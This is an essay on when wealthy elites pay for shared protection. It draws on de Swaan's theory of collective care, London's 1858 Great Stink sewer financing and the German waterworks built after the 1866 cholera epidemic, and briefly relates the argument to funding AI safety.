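# When powerful groups pay for protection that everyone shares

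## Why the rich seldom pay for shared protection, and when they might

A flood barrier, an army or a programme against an epidemic protects everybody in the area it covers, including people who paid nothing towards it. Economists call such protection a public good. It tends to be expensive, and the wealthy and powerful, who can best afford it, have usually resisted paying. They have a fairly good reason, since they can often buy protection of their own and will also benefit from the shared kind if somebody else pays for it.

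Still, some elites have paid, or let a government tax them, when they faced a danger they could not escape. An elite here means a group that is small relative to the population and holds much of its wealth or decision-making power. Scholars dispute how much the danger itself motivated them. The question now matters in practice because advanced AI could cause losses for the companies that build it, their investors and governments, along with everyone else. If those losses look large enough, the people who would bear them may have a self-interested reason to fund safety.

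### The merchant and the slum

The sociologist Abram de Swaan (2004), in *Zorg en de staat*, the Dutch edition of his *In Care of the State*, uses cholera in the nineteenth-century city to introduce the problem. Suppose a merchant's family lives a few streets from a slum with foul water. The slum households' lack of clean water raises the merchant's risk of dying, though they did not choose to endanger him. This is an external effect, a harm or benefit to others that results from one person's situation or conduct.

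The merchant can move to a healthier district. In de Swaan's account many families did, and cities separated into rich and poor quarters without anyone planning it. Moving is a form of insulation, which means private protection from a shared risk, whether by leaving, walling off, buying care or insuring. Here it protects the merchant only partly, because an epidemic can still spread from the slum, and it can halt the city's business even if it never reaches the merchant's new street. People may also wrongly believe that the insulation they paid for protects them, as when a family trusts the air on its hill but drinks from the same river as everyone else.

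Waterworks and sewers for the whole city would deal with the danger at its source, but they would require a steep rise in municipal taxes. Once the slum is clean, a merchant who fought the tax is as safe as one who paid it. Free riding means leaving others to pay for something you benefit from anyway.

The pipes are not quite a public good. De Swaan points out that a water company can refuse to connect a house that hasn't paid, whereas police patrols in principle benefit everyone in the district. The newly built richer quarters got their connections first, as paying subscribers. The remaining slums came last, very often under compulsion and at public expense, and the network protected the city as a whole only once they were connected. So a wealthy district that spends heavily on drains may be protecting only itself.

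### What counts as paying

Elites can fund protection in several ways, which differ in who ends up poorer. The simplest is a gift. An elite can also accept a tax, which costs it more reliably because the tax recurs each year. It can guarantee a city's loan, which costs nothing unless the city defaults, but the guarantor carries a real risk and the city may be unable to borrow without the guarantee. An industry can pay a levy on its own members. A group can also give up income, for instance when shipowners accept a quarantine or a manufacturer stops selling a profitable product. No money changes hands in that last case, so others can easily overlook the cost, but the people who bear it usually notice. According to Hossain, Moore and colleagues (1999) in *Elites, Poverty, and Development*, many elites in the early cholera epidemics had an interest in believing that cholera was not contagious,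 because contagion implied quarantines, which stopped trade.

Powerful groups can approve a reform without paying for it. A council of landlords can vote for a sewer and recover the tax from tenants through higher rents, and a manufacturer can add a levy to its prices. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) shows this separation in a model where a selfish elite sets the tax rate and splits the revenue between a public good and its own pocket. For each unit the elite pockets, institutions force it to give σ units to the citizens, so it keeps 1/(1 + σ) of whatever it diverts. A unit spent on the public good is worth α to the elite. If total revenue were fixed, the elite would fund the public good whenever α > 1/(1 + σ). A unit of public spending must therefore be worth more to the elite than a unit of cash when there is no accountability (σ = 0), but only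 a little over half as much when σ is close to 1.

Revenue in the model depends on how much income citizens hide. Citizens who ask what would happen if everyone hid as much as they do will declare more when the money goes to things they value, and this can lead even a thoroughly selfish elite to provide them. The model is purely theoretical, with the Nordic countries and Botswana as illustrations, so it cannot settle any historical case. Citizens pay all of the tax in the model, so an elite may deserve some credit for deciding to provide a public good even though it bears none of the cost.

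### Why protection became collective

De Swaan's question is why people made collective, national and binding arrangements against misfortunes that seem to strike them one at a time, such as illness or destitution. His answer begins with the dependence of rich and poor on each other. The poor threatened the established classes with disorder, disease and crime, and they were also useful, as workers and soldiers and later as customers and voters. Hossain and colleagues add military weakness to the list of threats: of 11,000 British volunteers for the Boer War, 8,000 failed on grounds of health and fitness, and the political elite took fright. (Theories of reform under threat of revolt, which put insurrection where de Swaan's example has cholera, belong to the same family.)

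No rich household could deal with any of this alone. But a joint effort would also benefit the rich households that gave nothing, and de Swaan thinks that the expectation of such free riding was usually enough to stop anyone from starting. In his view, elites fought largely among themselves over who would provide poor relief and sanitation and how to divide the costs.

In de Swaan's medieval example, a farmer who gave nothing risked the anger of able-bodied beggars, but one who gave freely soon attracted every beggar in the district. Each farmer could afford to be charitable only if his neighbours were too. In his account, the village priest solved this by assuring the farmers, often wrongly, that their neighbours gave at least as much as they did, and by threatening the stingy with damnation. Towns later faced the same dilemma with each other, since a town that fed the wandering poor attracted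 more of them. They overcame it because they wrongly believed that a workhouse would pay for itself out of the inmates' labour, so each was willing to build one whatever its neighbours did.

De Swaan expects large, collective and binding schemes to arrive sooner when nobody knows when harm will come or how large it will be, when nobody can be sure that the available remedies will work, and when one person's misfortune has strong and far-reaching effects on others. Uncertainty gives people a reason to pool their risks, because in a large and varied pool the many who are doing well can support the few who are not. But it doesn't give them a reason to force anyone to join, since they could buy commercial insurance instead. Voluntary schemes are inadequate because of the effects on others. My insurance policy doesn't stop me from catching an infection from an uninsured neighbour. De Swaan acknowledges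 that a bigger and more mixed pool spreads risk better but makes it harder for members to keep an eye on each other.

Cholera met all of these conditions. The wave of 1832 killed 18,000 people in England and as many again in Paris alone, outbreaks were unpredictable, and private precautions were unreliable. De Swaan calls the outbreaks a kind of object lesson in how city dwellers depended on one another. But a shared danger can evidently provoke hatred before it leads anyone to build drains. At first, the rich blamed the filthy habits and immorality of the poor, and some slum dwellers believed that the elite was poisoning them.

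The sharpest criticism of De Swaan's theory that bears on funding comes from Nijhuis (1990), in *De pastoor heeft het weer gedaan* (roughly, "The priest did it again"). Nijhuis asks where this priest comes from and why the farmers trust him. De Swaan cannot point to the parish as an existing community, because he argues that the parish itself grew out of the shared charity. The theory therefore assumes some of the trust it is meant to explain. Nijhuis also observes that much medieval relief went to old people and invalids, who threatened nobody. A town that weighed only the cost of relief against the cost of robbery would have expelled them.

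I think both objections are right, in that de Swaan explains why elites wanted protection better than he explains how they overcame the first obstacle.

Duty and fear often both give an elite reason to pay for shared protection, so evidence that it was in danger is not enough to show that it paid because of the danger.

### What an elite has to believe

People will not pay for protection against a danger they do not recognise. Hossain and colleagues therefore look at beliefs, using three conditions from the economist John Toye's *Nationalising the Anti‐Poverty Agenda* (1999). Better-off people mobilise against poverty to the extent that they think the problem calls for action, that action may serve their own interests, and that a workable remedy exists.

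The main illustration is Charles Booth, who in 1889 began to publish a vast survey of London life. Booth told well-off readers that a third of the city lived below a "poverty line", that most of these people were hard-working, and that their distress could spread into wider unrest, citing that year's dock strike as an example. Private charity grew, and within two decades the government had laid the foundations of a welfare state. The living standards of the poor had already been rising when Booth wrote, but his readers' picture of poverty changed. We can't tell from this sequence how much of the later legislation Booth caused, but it suggests that perceived danger can change independently of actual danger.

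De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000), in *Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, identify three similar elements, which they call social consciousness: awareness that the groups in a society depend on each other, some sense of responsibility for the poor, and belief in a feasible remedy. They also hypothesize that elites will consider reform more readily when they expect its cost to be divided fairly. Their elites are a much narrower group than a town's property owners, as a rule of thumb the people in the top 0.1 per cent on at least two of power, property and prestige.

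In *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites*, Reis found from a survey and in-depth interviews that the elites saw poverty as a source of harm to themselves and believed in effective remedies, but did not consider it their responsibility to act. So elites may not act even when a problem harms them and they believe it can be remedied, at least when the problem is as diffuse as poverty. It is easy to agree that something should be done about such a problem and to assume that somebody else will do it.

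### A test for when paying makes sense

The self-interested part of the argument fits in one line. A group gains by paying for a programme if

d × L × (1 − e) > s × C

Here d is how much the programme reduces the probability of the harm, L is the group's loss if the harm happens, e is the share of that loss the group can avoid privately, C is the cost of the programme, and s is the group's share of that cost. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss it would cause, so d × L is how much the programme reduces the group's expected loss, before accounting for what the group can avoid privately.

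Suppose a programme costs 3 million and lowers the probability of a disaster by six percentage points (d = 0.06). The city's elite would lose 30 million in the disaster, has no private escape, and would pay 40 per cent of the bill. Its expected gain is 0.06 × 30 million = 1.8 million and its cost is 0.4 × 3 million = 1.2 million, so it should pay. If its members can avoid half the loss by leaving town (e = 0.5), the gain drops to 0.9 million and they refuse, although the danger to everyone else is unchanged. Paying stops being worthwhile for them once they can avoid more than a third of the loss (e > 1/3).

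Other terms can also stop the programme. If the elite believes that the works will cut the risk by only three percentage points, its gain is again 0.9 million. If it has to pay more than 60 per cent of the cost, it refuses even when it cannot leave, which helps to explain why elites quarrel bitterly over how to divide the cost.

The inequality is crude. It leaves out duty, reputation and the ways the poor are useful to the rich, and it ignores that people will often pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. It also omits the cost of private escape. A family that could give up its country house once the city was safe would save the cost of the house too, so the test predicts refusal somewhat too often.

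### Ten people who would all gain

A bigger problem is that an elite is made up of more than one person. If the group has ten equal members and no private escape, each stands to lose 3 million. Each would gain 0.18 million from the programme for a 0.12 million share of the cost, so everyone would come out ahead. But no member would pay the full 1.2 million alone to gain 0.18 million.

A member may not have good reason to pay even the small share. Suppose the programme would go ahead slightly smaller without that member's money, and protection would shrink in proportion. By not paying, the member would save 120,000, cut the budget by 4 per cent and lose about 7,200 worth of protection. The American economist Mancur Olson drew a general conclusion about latent groups, which are too large for any single contribution to make a noticeable difference. As Nijhuis restates it, self-interested members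 of such a group will not produce a public good unless some power compels them, even though all of them would benefit.

A pledge that takes effect only if all ten members sign would give each a reason to sign if the threat to cancel were believable, since a member who refused would lose 0.18 million to save 0.12 million. But the threat isn't very believable, because if one member holds out, the other nine can still split the bill at about 0.133 million each and come out ahead. Even seven members can do this, at about 0.171 million each, though six cannot. Up to three members can therefore hope to ride free, and everyone would like to be one of them. A binding pool with penalties for those who leave or never join removes that hope, and so does a tax.

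The rich are also more likely to pay when wealth is concentrated. If one member held 70 per cent of the wealth at risk, that member would gain 1.26 million, enough to justify paying the group's whole 1.2 million even if the others paid nothing. Partly for this reason, Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones. Otherwise, de Swaan sees only two solutions, mutual trust and compulsion, and he thinks each makes the other easier. People who trust one another find it easier to force the few who refuse, and everyone is less suspicious when they know that refusers will have to pay.

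### Five questions for each case

In the test, e is whether the group believes it can escape the danger. Elites who felt safe had little reason to pay, even where they were wrong. This was true of elites in Hamburg before its last great cholera epidemic, and of those interviewed in Bangladesh and South Africa a century later.

Hossain and colleagues report that the terror of the 1830s epidemics had little lasting effect on sanitary reform, and that elites backed large public works only after they accepted that such diseases thrived in the living conditions of the poor. Their understanding of the cause didn't have to be fully correct. Miasma theory, the belief that foul air caused diseases such as cholera, was wrong, but it still led people to focus on filth.

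A well-designed remedy is not enough if nobody can carry it out. Most states at the time of the early epidemics were too weak or too decentralised to enforce sanitary measures. A group that distrusts the government will also put d close to zero, even if the engineering is sound.

When no one can hold the members of a powerful group to paying their share, the group may refuse to pay even though each member wants the protection, because each expects the others not to pay. Solving this problem takes a different approach from overcoming indifference.

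Payment after a disaster is much less surprising than payment before one, because a disaster raises people's estimate of the risk and can end arguments about its cause. But it comes too late for the losses already suffered. A city that survives an epidemic can build its waterworks before the next one, but if the payers would not recover from a harm, they have no second chance to prevent it.

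## London's sewers after the Great Stink of 1858

Three cholera epidemics killed about 31,000 Londoners between 1831 and 1854, and after each one the city still had no system for keeping its sewage out of the Thames. Parliament arranged to pay for one in the summer of 1858, when there was no epidemic but the river smelled so bad that members struggled to work beside it. The Great Stink, as the press called it, has become a common example of powerful people fixing a problem once they suffer from it themselves.

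Members of Parliament decided whether London would get its sewers, and the wealthier occupiers of London property faced the largest individual bills. These two elites overlapped, since many members kept a house in London, but most members could vote for the scheme without taxing the people who had elected them.

### A plan, a board and no money

The epidemics led to some reform. In 1848 Parliament merged most of the local sewer authorities into one commission, though the City of London, the old and wealthy district at the centre, insisted on running its own sewers (Uekotter, 2018, *The Power of the Water System*). Parliament also required householders to drain into the sewers instead of into cesspools, which moved the filth from under their houses into the river. The architect and MP William Tite said in a debate on 25 June 1858 that about 90 million gallons of sewage entered the Thames each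 day, and that only 400 million gallons of fresh water came down to dilute it (Hansard, the published record of Parliament). Much of the sewage went out with the tide and came back with the next one.

The engineer Joseph Bazalgette proposed intercepting sewers, running roughly parallel to the Thames, that would catch the contents of the existing sewers before they reached the river and carry them to outfalls east of the city. He began work on the scheme in 1854 with another engineer, William Haywood, and finished his detailed plans in June 1856.

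By then he was working for the Metropolitan Board of Works, a new authority for the whole of London. It originated in a bill on the capital's local government, which Hansard dates to 16 March 1855. Ratepayers, the occupiers or owners who paid local property tax (rates), elected the Board indirectly, through a process involving parish vestries. The Board had just over forty members, all men, and critics called it the "Board of Words".

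The Board was responsible for main drainage, but its plans needed approval from the First Commissioner of Works, a government minister. Sir Benjamin Hall, who held that post until early 1858, rejected two of them because he thought the outfalls were too close to London. He asked three other engineers for advice, and they proposed taking the sewage much further downstream for over £5.4 million, more than twice Bazalgette's highest estimate of £2.4 million. Sir Benjamin complained that the Board then put off considering the matter until October 1858.

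Even with approval, the Board had no good way to borrow. It could in theory set any rate it liked, but each rate lasted only a year, so lenders would advance little against it and charge high interest. Sir Benjamin had foreseen this and included a clause in his original 1855 bill that let the Treasury lend to the Board on the security of the rates, but he withdrew the clause because the Conservatives opposed it. Members of Parliament had been arguing over who should pay for work on the river since at least 1853, when a speaker in Hansard attacked a private company for wanting London's taxpayers to guarantee a 3 per cent dividend on its Thames works.

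### The river comes to Parliament

June 1858 was hot and dry, and the Thames fell, leaving sewage on its banks. On 25 June the MP Owen Stanley told the Commons that the stench was intolerable in the committee rooms and had now reached the chamber. He was "glad the evil had come home to themselves", because he thought the public would get relief sooner. The man who ran the building's ventilation had written to the Speaker that he could no longer take responsibility for members' health. In one of the courts next door, a surgeon swore that the air was dangerous to breathe, and the judge offered to adjourn.

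Another member suggested holding the rest of the session somewhere healthier and said that families were already leaving London. Moving would have been a simple form of insulation and would have done nothing for the people who stayed behind.

The government at first denied responsibility. Lord John Manners, the new First Commissioner, said that the law gave ministers no power to act and that nobody could foresee the cost. Other members disagreed about who should pay. One wanted the nation to share the expense because the sewers would also serve the Queen, Parliament and the courts. George Bentinck replied that it was monstrous for the richest city in the world to ask the country for help. He said that without good sewers people would desert London, and that the loss would be ten times the cost of the works. By his figures, the sewers would be worth building if they reduced the chance of that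 desertion by more than ten percentage points.

Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the same sitting that the Board's real problem was a shortage of funds. On 15 July (some modern accounts wrongly say June), he introduced a bill to provide them. It became law on 2 August.

### How the £3 million was raised

Disraeli set out the scheme in a speech recorded in Hansard. The Board would charge Londoners a main drainage rate of 3d in the pound for forty years. This would be an earmarked tax, meaning one whose revenue is reserved for a stated purpose. It would raise about £140,000 a year, allowing the Board to borrow £3 million and repay it gradually.

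But the rate was not enough to attract lenders. Most London institutions with large sums to invest had rules that allowed lending only on land or government securities. The Treasury therefore guaranteed the principal and interest on up to £3 million of borrowing at no more than 4 per cent. The government would pay only if the Board could not, and Disraeli thought it might never have to pay anything.

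If the Board borrowed £300,000 every six months during construction, as Disraeli expected, £140,000 a year would be barely enough to repay the £3 million in forty years at 4 per cent interest. Borrowing it all at once would have required about £152,000 a year. Ratepayers would pay £5.6 million in total.

The bill also let the Board proceed without approval from the First Commissioner or Parliament. Some members thought this reckless. According to Hansard, Robert Lowe argued at the second reading on 19 July that the Board's plan was cheap only at first. He estimated that pumping, treating the sewage and removing the residue would eventually cost £151,000 a year. Adding the capital value of those payments brought his estimate of the plan's total cost to about £7 million, the same as the longer scheme. He also argued that London would outgrow the Board's plan by 1871.

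The railway engineer Robert Stephenson answered this objection on 22 July, in a debate recorded in Hansard. He said that both plans started with intercepting sewers, so the Board could build those first and extend them later if necessary. In the meantime it would save £3 million, which would double in seventeen years, and somebody might find a better way to treat sewage. Parliament gave the Board the money and left it to choose between the engineers' plans. MPs were still objecting on 24 July, at the bill's last stage in the Commons, when Hansard records one speaker saying that few of the Board's members had any special qualification for the work.

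### Who carried the debt

London's ratepayers paid for the sewers. According to Hansard, the minister who presented the bill to the House of Lords said that the government would make no grant from national taxation. Instead, the government guaranteed the Metropolitan Board of Works's loans so that the Board could borrow more cheaply.

A rate of 3d in the pound is 1.25 per cent of a property's assessed annual value. The occupier of a house assessed at £20 a year would pay five shillings, and the occupier of a mansion assessed at £400 would pay £5. The total charge averaged a little over a shilling a year for each of about two and a half million Londoners.

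So the rich paid more in cash but probably a smaller share of their income, because the tax was a flat rate on the value of housing, and poorer families usually spend a larger share of their income on housing. The debates include no figures by income to measure this. Members did notice a related unfairness. On 19 July, Sir Henry Willoughby asked whether owners would pay anything, since it seemed harsh to charge someone who occupied a house for one year for works that benefited the property.

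Some of the most powerful occupiers paid no rates. Palaces, dockyards and government offices were exempt, although their drains emptied into the same river. Hansard shows that one member tried to delay the bill on the morning of 22 July, partly for this reason. Disraeli agreed in principle that public buildings should not be exempt, but refused to deal with the question in this bill. Londoners also paid a duty of 1s 1d on every ton of coal, which a speaker in Hansard for 9 July complained had taken nearly £2 million from them.

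In terms of the previous section's test, members of Parliament perceived a large loss (L) and paid a very small share of the cost (s). A landowner who sat for a distant county and rented a London house would pay the drainage rate only on that house. Willoughby reminded his colleagues that they were taxing London, not their own constituents. The Great Stink is therefore much better evidence that an exposed elite will remove an obstacle than that it will tax itself.

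### How a mistaken theory helped

The smell frightened members because they believed in miasma theory. Stanley warned of a pestilence unlike any since the great plague. He cited an inquest in which the jury blamed vapours from the Thames for a boatman's death from cholera. But another member denied that the river air was unwholesome, citing a doctor from the *Dreadnought*, a hospital ship on the river, though Stanley had quoted the ship's medical officer as saying the opposite.

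The London physician John Snow had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing contaminated water, but few had accepted this. Bazalgette's sewers worked largely because they kept sewage away from drinking water. They also removed the smell, so anyone who believed that foul air caused disease (the miasma theory) had reason to support them.

Miasma theory, the mistaken belief that foul air spread disease, had helped to create the problem. Reformers who feared the air from cesspools and stagnant sewers had flushed their contents into the Thames while some companies were still drawing drinking water from its tidal stretch. By 1858 the same belief helped the case for new sewers, perhaps more than the truth would have. An Act of 1852 had already made the companies that used the Thames move their intakes above the tidal river. Members of Parliament who accepted John Snow's view that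 contaminated water spread cholera could have checked where their own water came from. Many of those in the wealthy west of the city would have concluded that they were fairly safe, whereas miasma theory implied that everyone who could smell the river was in danger.

A cholera outbreak in 1866 partly tested the new sewers. It killed more than 5,000 Londoners, most of them in the East End, where the new low-level sewer was not yet working. The rest of the city had relatively few deaths. The East London Water Company had let water from uncovered reservoirs by the polluted River Lea get into its supply. William Farr, the government statistician, compared deaths by water supplier and concluded that the company's water had spread the disease.

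The pattern of the outbreak fits the view that the sewers protected people, but the East End also had a different water company from the west and was poorer and more crowded, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sewers. Some of the west's good fortune probably came from the change of water intakes, which the Great Stink did not cause. The outbreak does show fairly clearly that a district could remain exposed while its ratepayers were already paying for the works.

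### Did members act only because they suffered?

The simplest evidence for the popular claim is the order of events. Parliament had not passed this Act after some 31,000 deaths, but it did after a few weeks of stench at Westminster. Stanley had expected this, and newspapers at the time said the smell had all but forced Parliament to legislate.

Yet the smell had faded before the important votes. Thomas Headlam, who opposed the bill, told the Commons on 19 July that he had been on the river the day before and had noticed nothing offensive between Chelsea and Westminster. Another opponent said that the hot weather had passed and that members should use the recess to read the evidence. Members therefore had an easy excuse to wait until the following year, but on 22 July the House rejected a three-month delay by 133 votes to 11. A few days later the Duke of Newcastle told the Lords that any action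 was better than none, even at the risk of a mistake, because a less healthy season might bring a public calamity. These politicians surely remembered the smell, but they were no longer acting to escape it.

Well before 1858, householders in well-off parts of London applied to connect their homes to the public sewers at their own expense, though the law did not yet require it. *Who Flushed First*, an undergraduate dissertation by Ursula Hall (2025), uses sewer registers to follow private drainage on 143 streets in four well-off parishes between 1812 and 1847. Hall uses the number of servants per household in 1841 as a stand-in for income. The top tenth of streets by this measure got their drains 8.4 years earlier than the rest on average, but the link with income was weak across the whole sample.

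One reason is that richer people paid for drains on the poorest streets. No household there had paid for its own, and in most cases Hall traced the money to wealthy people living nearby. In 1826, for example, a baronet, Sir Richard Sutton, paid to drain a court. This may have been charity, but more than a quarter of the recorded occupations on these streets were in domestic service, so some donors were probably paying to drain their own servants' homes. The sample covers only four rich parishes and leaves out streets where nobody applied, so it cannot represent London as a whole.

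The registers suggest that many wealthy Londoners wanted drainage and bought it for themselves decades before the Great Stink. Their drains led to the public sewers, which emptied into the Thames. This moved the danger from the house to the river, where no household could deal with it alone. By 1858, members of Parliament who had good drains at home were meeting beside the river that received everyone's sewage.

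Parliament could act so fast because the Board and the plans already existed. Bazalgette had finished his designs two years earlier, the engineers agreed on intercepting sewers, and Sir Benjamin Hall had recognised in 1855 that the work would need Treasury support. If the same summer had come ten years earlier, members could have been just as frightened but had no scheme to finance.

Uekotter remarks that the political effects of single events such as the Great Stink are always debatable, and it is hard to tell how much the smell mattered in this case. The Conservative party opposed Treasury loans to the Board in 1855 and proposed a Treasury guarantee in 1858. The stench may well have changed its mind, but the party had also moved from opposition into government, and ministers could expect the blame if an epidemic followed.

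## German waterworks after the cholera of 1866

Nobody can check what Parliament would have done in the summer of 1858 without the smell in London. Germany allows a better test because its towns can be compared with one another. In 1866 cholera killed nearly 115,000 people in Prussia, the largest German state, but it missed many German towns. Over the next decades, each town made its own decision about building a waterworks. If a shared danger makes elites pay, the towns that suffered should have built sooner.

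*Private Interest in the Public Good* (Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner, 2026) compared more than 2,500 towns and found that they did. It also proposes that the businessmen who ran many of these towns paid because cholera threatened to kill skilled workers they needed, a motive that hardly came up at Westminster.

### Who ran a German town

A modern waterworks drew water from a river or from underground, pumped it to a reservoir and piped it to houses. The system took up a large part of a town's budget. *Elite Structure and the Provision of Health-Promoting Public Goods* (Krieger, 2020) explains that Prussian councils alone decided whether to build one and how to finance it. Electoral law kept the councils in the hands of the wealthy. In Dortmund, only 2,743 of more than 45,000 inhabitants could vote in the municipal election of 1873. The elite in this case are the councillors and the taxpayers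 who elected them.

Votes did not count equally either. Officials ranked voters by how much tax they paid and divided them into three classes, each of which paid a third of the total and chose a third of the council. In Essen in 1891, the head of the Krupp steel firm was the only voter in the first class. He chose as many councillors as the 393 voters in the second class or the 3,650 in the third.

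So the people with the most votes also had the largest tax bills, which was not true of the members of Parliament who taxed London. Krupp could not approve a waterworks and leave his neighbours to pay for it. As Olson would have expected, he also had less reason to wait for them, because he would receive so much of the benefit. Consistent with this, *Water, Politics, and Disease* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) reports that German towns where the rich had an especially large share of income were more likely to build waterworks.

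A waterworks earns money from its customers, so the elite may have ended up paying much less than the cost of construction. A council that built its own works still took on the debt and the risk that too few households would sign up. Some councils, including those of Berlin, Altona and Magdeburg, would not accept this and left the early work to private companies. By the beginning of the twentieth century, however, Prussian municipalities owned 94 per cent of the water companies.

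### Towns with cholera and towns without

In any given year, a waterworks had a 1.1 per cent chance of opening in a town that had escaped the epidemic. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner found that the chance was 0.4 percentage points higher in towns that cholera had reached, an increase of about 35 per cent. By 1911 the affected towns were 11 percentage points more likely to have a waterworks.

The small yearly difference adds up. If the yearly chances of getting a waterworks had stayed at 1.1 and 1.5 per cent for 45 years, about 39 per cent of the spared towns and 49 per cent of the affected ones would have had one by the end. That ten-point gap is close to the reported gap. On the same assumption, about four in five of the waterworks in the affected towns would have existed by 1911 even without the epidemic.

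Most of these towns were small. *The Mortality Impact of Cholera in Germany* (Kappner 2025) lists 2,685 German cities, including nearly every place that held a town charter at some point between 1831 and 1914, and finds the highest death rates in those with 1,000 to 3,000 inhabitants. Only 291 cities had reached 15,000 inhabitants by 1904. Among those larger cities, the share with waterworks rose from 13 per cent in 1870 to 92 per cent in 1900, according to *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán 2024). Hardly any large city still lacked a waterworks in 1911, so cholera could only have affected when large cities built theirs, and the 11-point gap must come almost entirely from small towns.

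A simple comparison of affected and spared towns can mislead because cholera did not strike at random. Epidemics were more common in large, fast-growing and prosperous cities, which would probably have built waterworks early anyway, and this would make cholera look more influential than it was. But the disease was also at its worst, at least in the early epidemics, in the less developed north-east, where towns had less money for pipes, and this would hide some of its influence. It is hard to say in advance which error is larger.

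### Following the soldiers

The war between Prussia and Austria in the summer of 1866 offers a way around this. Armies crossed central Europe while cholera was already present, and the soldiers carried it with them. By October, more than 800 of the towns and rural counties in Kappner's records had cholera at the same time.

Generals chose their routes for military reasons, not because a town's wells were foul or its council was already considering piped water. Of two similar market towns, one might lie on a route and the other well away from it. If soldiers brought a severe outbreak to the first, and it then built a waterworks sooner than the second, the epidemic is a more likely explanation than some older difference between the towns.

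Few pairs of towns are so well matched, and soldiers were not the only carriers of cholera. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner therefore used an epidemiological model, which simulates how an infection spreads from place to place, to isolate the part of each town's cholera deaths that came from troop movements. They then tested whether these deaths alone predicted the building of waterworks. If cholera and waterworks were linked only because growing towns tended to have more of both, the deaths caused by troop movements should not have predicted waterworks. They did, which supports the result of the simpler comparison.

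The method is valid only if troop movements affected waterworks solely by spreading cholera. Armies in 1866 relied on railways, and towns on a railway line were likely to grow faster and attract more industry, so the model has to separate the effect of the infection soldiers carried from the railway's other effects. Prussia also annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt that year, so towns there came under a new government, and some also had an epidemic. If Prussian rule encouraged building, and if troops passed through the annexed towns more than others, the comparison would wrongly attribute some of the effect of Prussian rule to cholera.

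Other influences could make the estimate too low, because comparing towns hit by cholera with spared towns misses whatever frightened or persuaded both. The spared towns had newspapers, and their councillors knew what had happened nearby. After the epidemic Max von Pettenkofer, a well-known Munich expert on hygiene, organised a conference on cholera, and the associations and journals that followed reached town councillors around the country.

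In an earlier and much simpler check, Gallardo-Albarrán compared the rise in deaths in 77 Prussian cities in 1866 with the years in which they completed their waterworks, and found little connection. Some cities where deaths had risen by more than 75 per cent completed theirs in the late 1860s and early 1870s, but so did others that had suffered far less, and one group of badly hit cities waited until the 1890s. This is weaker evidence against the later result than it may appear, because raising each city's yearly chance of opening a waterworks by 0.4 percentage points would have added only about one opening every three years among the 77 cities, too few to see on a chart.

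### A lathe without a turner

About two-thirds of those who died in the cholera epidemics were of working age, and skilled workers died along with the rest. If a machine shop has ten lathes and ten trained turners, and one turner dies, the owner loses both his work and the use of a lathe until he finds or trains a replacement. A landowner who loses one of ten reapers can usually hire another before the harvest is over. Economists call capital and skill complements because each is worth more when the other is plentiful.

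A factory owner might save his family by taking them to the country until the epidemic ended, but he could not take his workforce. In the test from the first section, e (the share of the loss that the group can avoid privately) may therefore be high for the owner's life and close to zero for his profits.

Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner tested this by examining which towns built waterworks in response to cholera. Towns with strong commercial and industrial elites, whose businesses depended on skilled labour, built them. Few towns dominated by agricultural elites did, even after severe epidemics. Industrialists could also have wanted the water for their factories, since steelmaking and textile finishing use a lot of it, but accounting for water-intensive industries did not change the result.

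Reformers at the time thought employers would listen to this kind of argument. The English reformer Edwin Chadwick had argued that clean towns would lose fewer breadwinners and so have fewer widows and orphans to support. Pettenkofer told Munich that disease was costing the city money, and in the 1860s public health associations made the same case to liberal businessmen. The reformers' choice of argument doesn't prove that it persuaded anyone, but it is some evidence, because they knew their audience better than we do.

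Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner (2025) found in *Epidemics and urban growth* that each additional percentage point of cholera mortality reduced a Prussian city's growth by about 0.5 per cent just afterwards. After the epidemics of 1865 to 1874, growth returned to normal within about three years. That seems short compared with the decades a town would spend paying off a waterworks.

Population figures probably understate the problem for employers. If a farm labourer moves to a town after a turner dies, the population recovers but the lathe is still idle. Illness also stopped far more work than death did. About 15 per cent of all cholera cases were fatal, so an epidemic that killed 2 per cent of a town's inhabitants would have infected about 13 per cent, although many of those cases were mild.

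An employer who paid for waterworks after 1866 must have been thinking about the next epidemic. It was reasonable to expect one, because cholera had returned to Prussia repeatedly since 1831. It returned again in 1873, in what turned out to be the last major outbreak there, but in 1880 well over half of the larger German cities still had no waterworks. By the time those cities built them, cholera had mostly gone. Perhaps employers still feared it, or worried about typhoid instead. Or the 1866 epidemic may have led to plans and committees that took years to produce results.

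The contrast between industrial and agricultural towns also has other possible explanations. Industrial towns had more money to spend on waterworks. Factory owners were also more likely to live near their workers, whereas a landowner's family might live on an estate some distance away, so factory owners could have been protecting their own health rather than their profits. The troop movements help to show that cholera led to building, but they cannot show which explanation is right, because towns did not become industrial or agricultural at random.

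### Landowners and strikes

Krieger's study of Prussia offers some independent evidence about motives. It covers 5,144 politicians who served between 1867 and 1914 as heads of counties or as members of the Prussian or German parliament. Krieger counted politicians as part of the landowning elite if they or their close relatives owned agricultural estates, and as landless otherwise. Landless politicians could still be very rich, but their money did not come from land. Krieger measured their power in each county by the share of posts they held there.

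Krieger compared this share with the provision of eight things that improve health, including hospitals, sewers, piped water and slaughterhouses. Counties with more powerful landless elites provided more of these. But landless elites might have been more powerful in places that were already richer or more urban, so Krieger also used soil texture, which affects landowners' power and which politicians can't change. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ from the average) in landless power raised provision by 0.3 standard deviations. This method fails if soil also affected health spending in some other way, for instance by making a county richer, but Krieger argues this is unlikely.

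Landless elites seem to have had different motives for different kinds of spending. They provided more medical care, such as hospitals, where the workers' movement was well organised and strikes were a threat. They spent more on preventing outbreaks where workplaces were crowded and an infection would spread quickly among the staff. Fear of organised workers may therefore help to explain the hospitals, but spending on waterworks, which prevent outbreaks, fits better with fear of losing workers to disease.

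Krieger doubts that workers' health was worth less to agricultural employers, since physical fitness matters a great deal on a farm. If Krieger is right, the difference lies in how fast disease spread at work and how hard it was to replace a trained worker.

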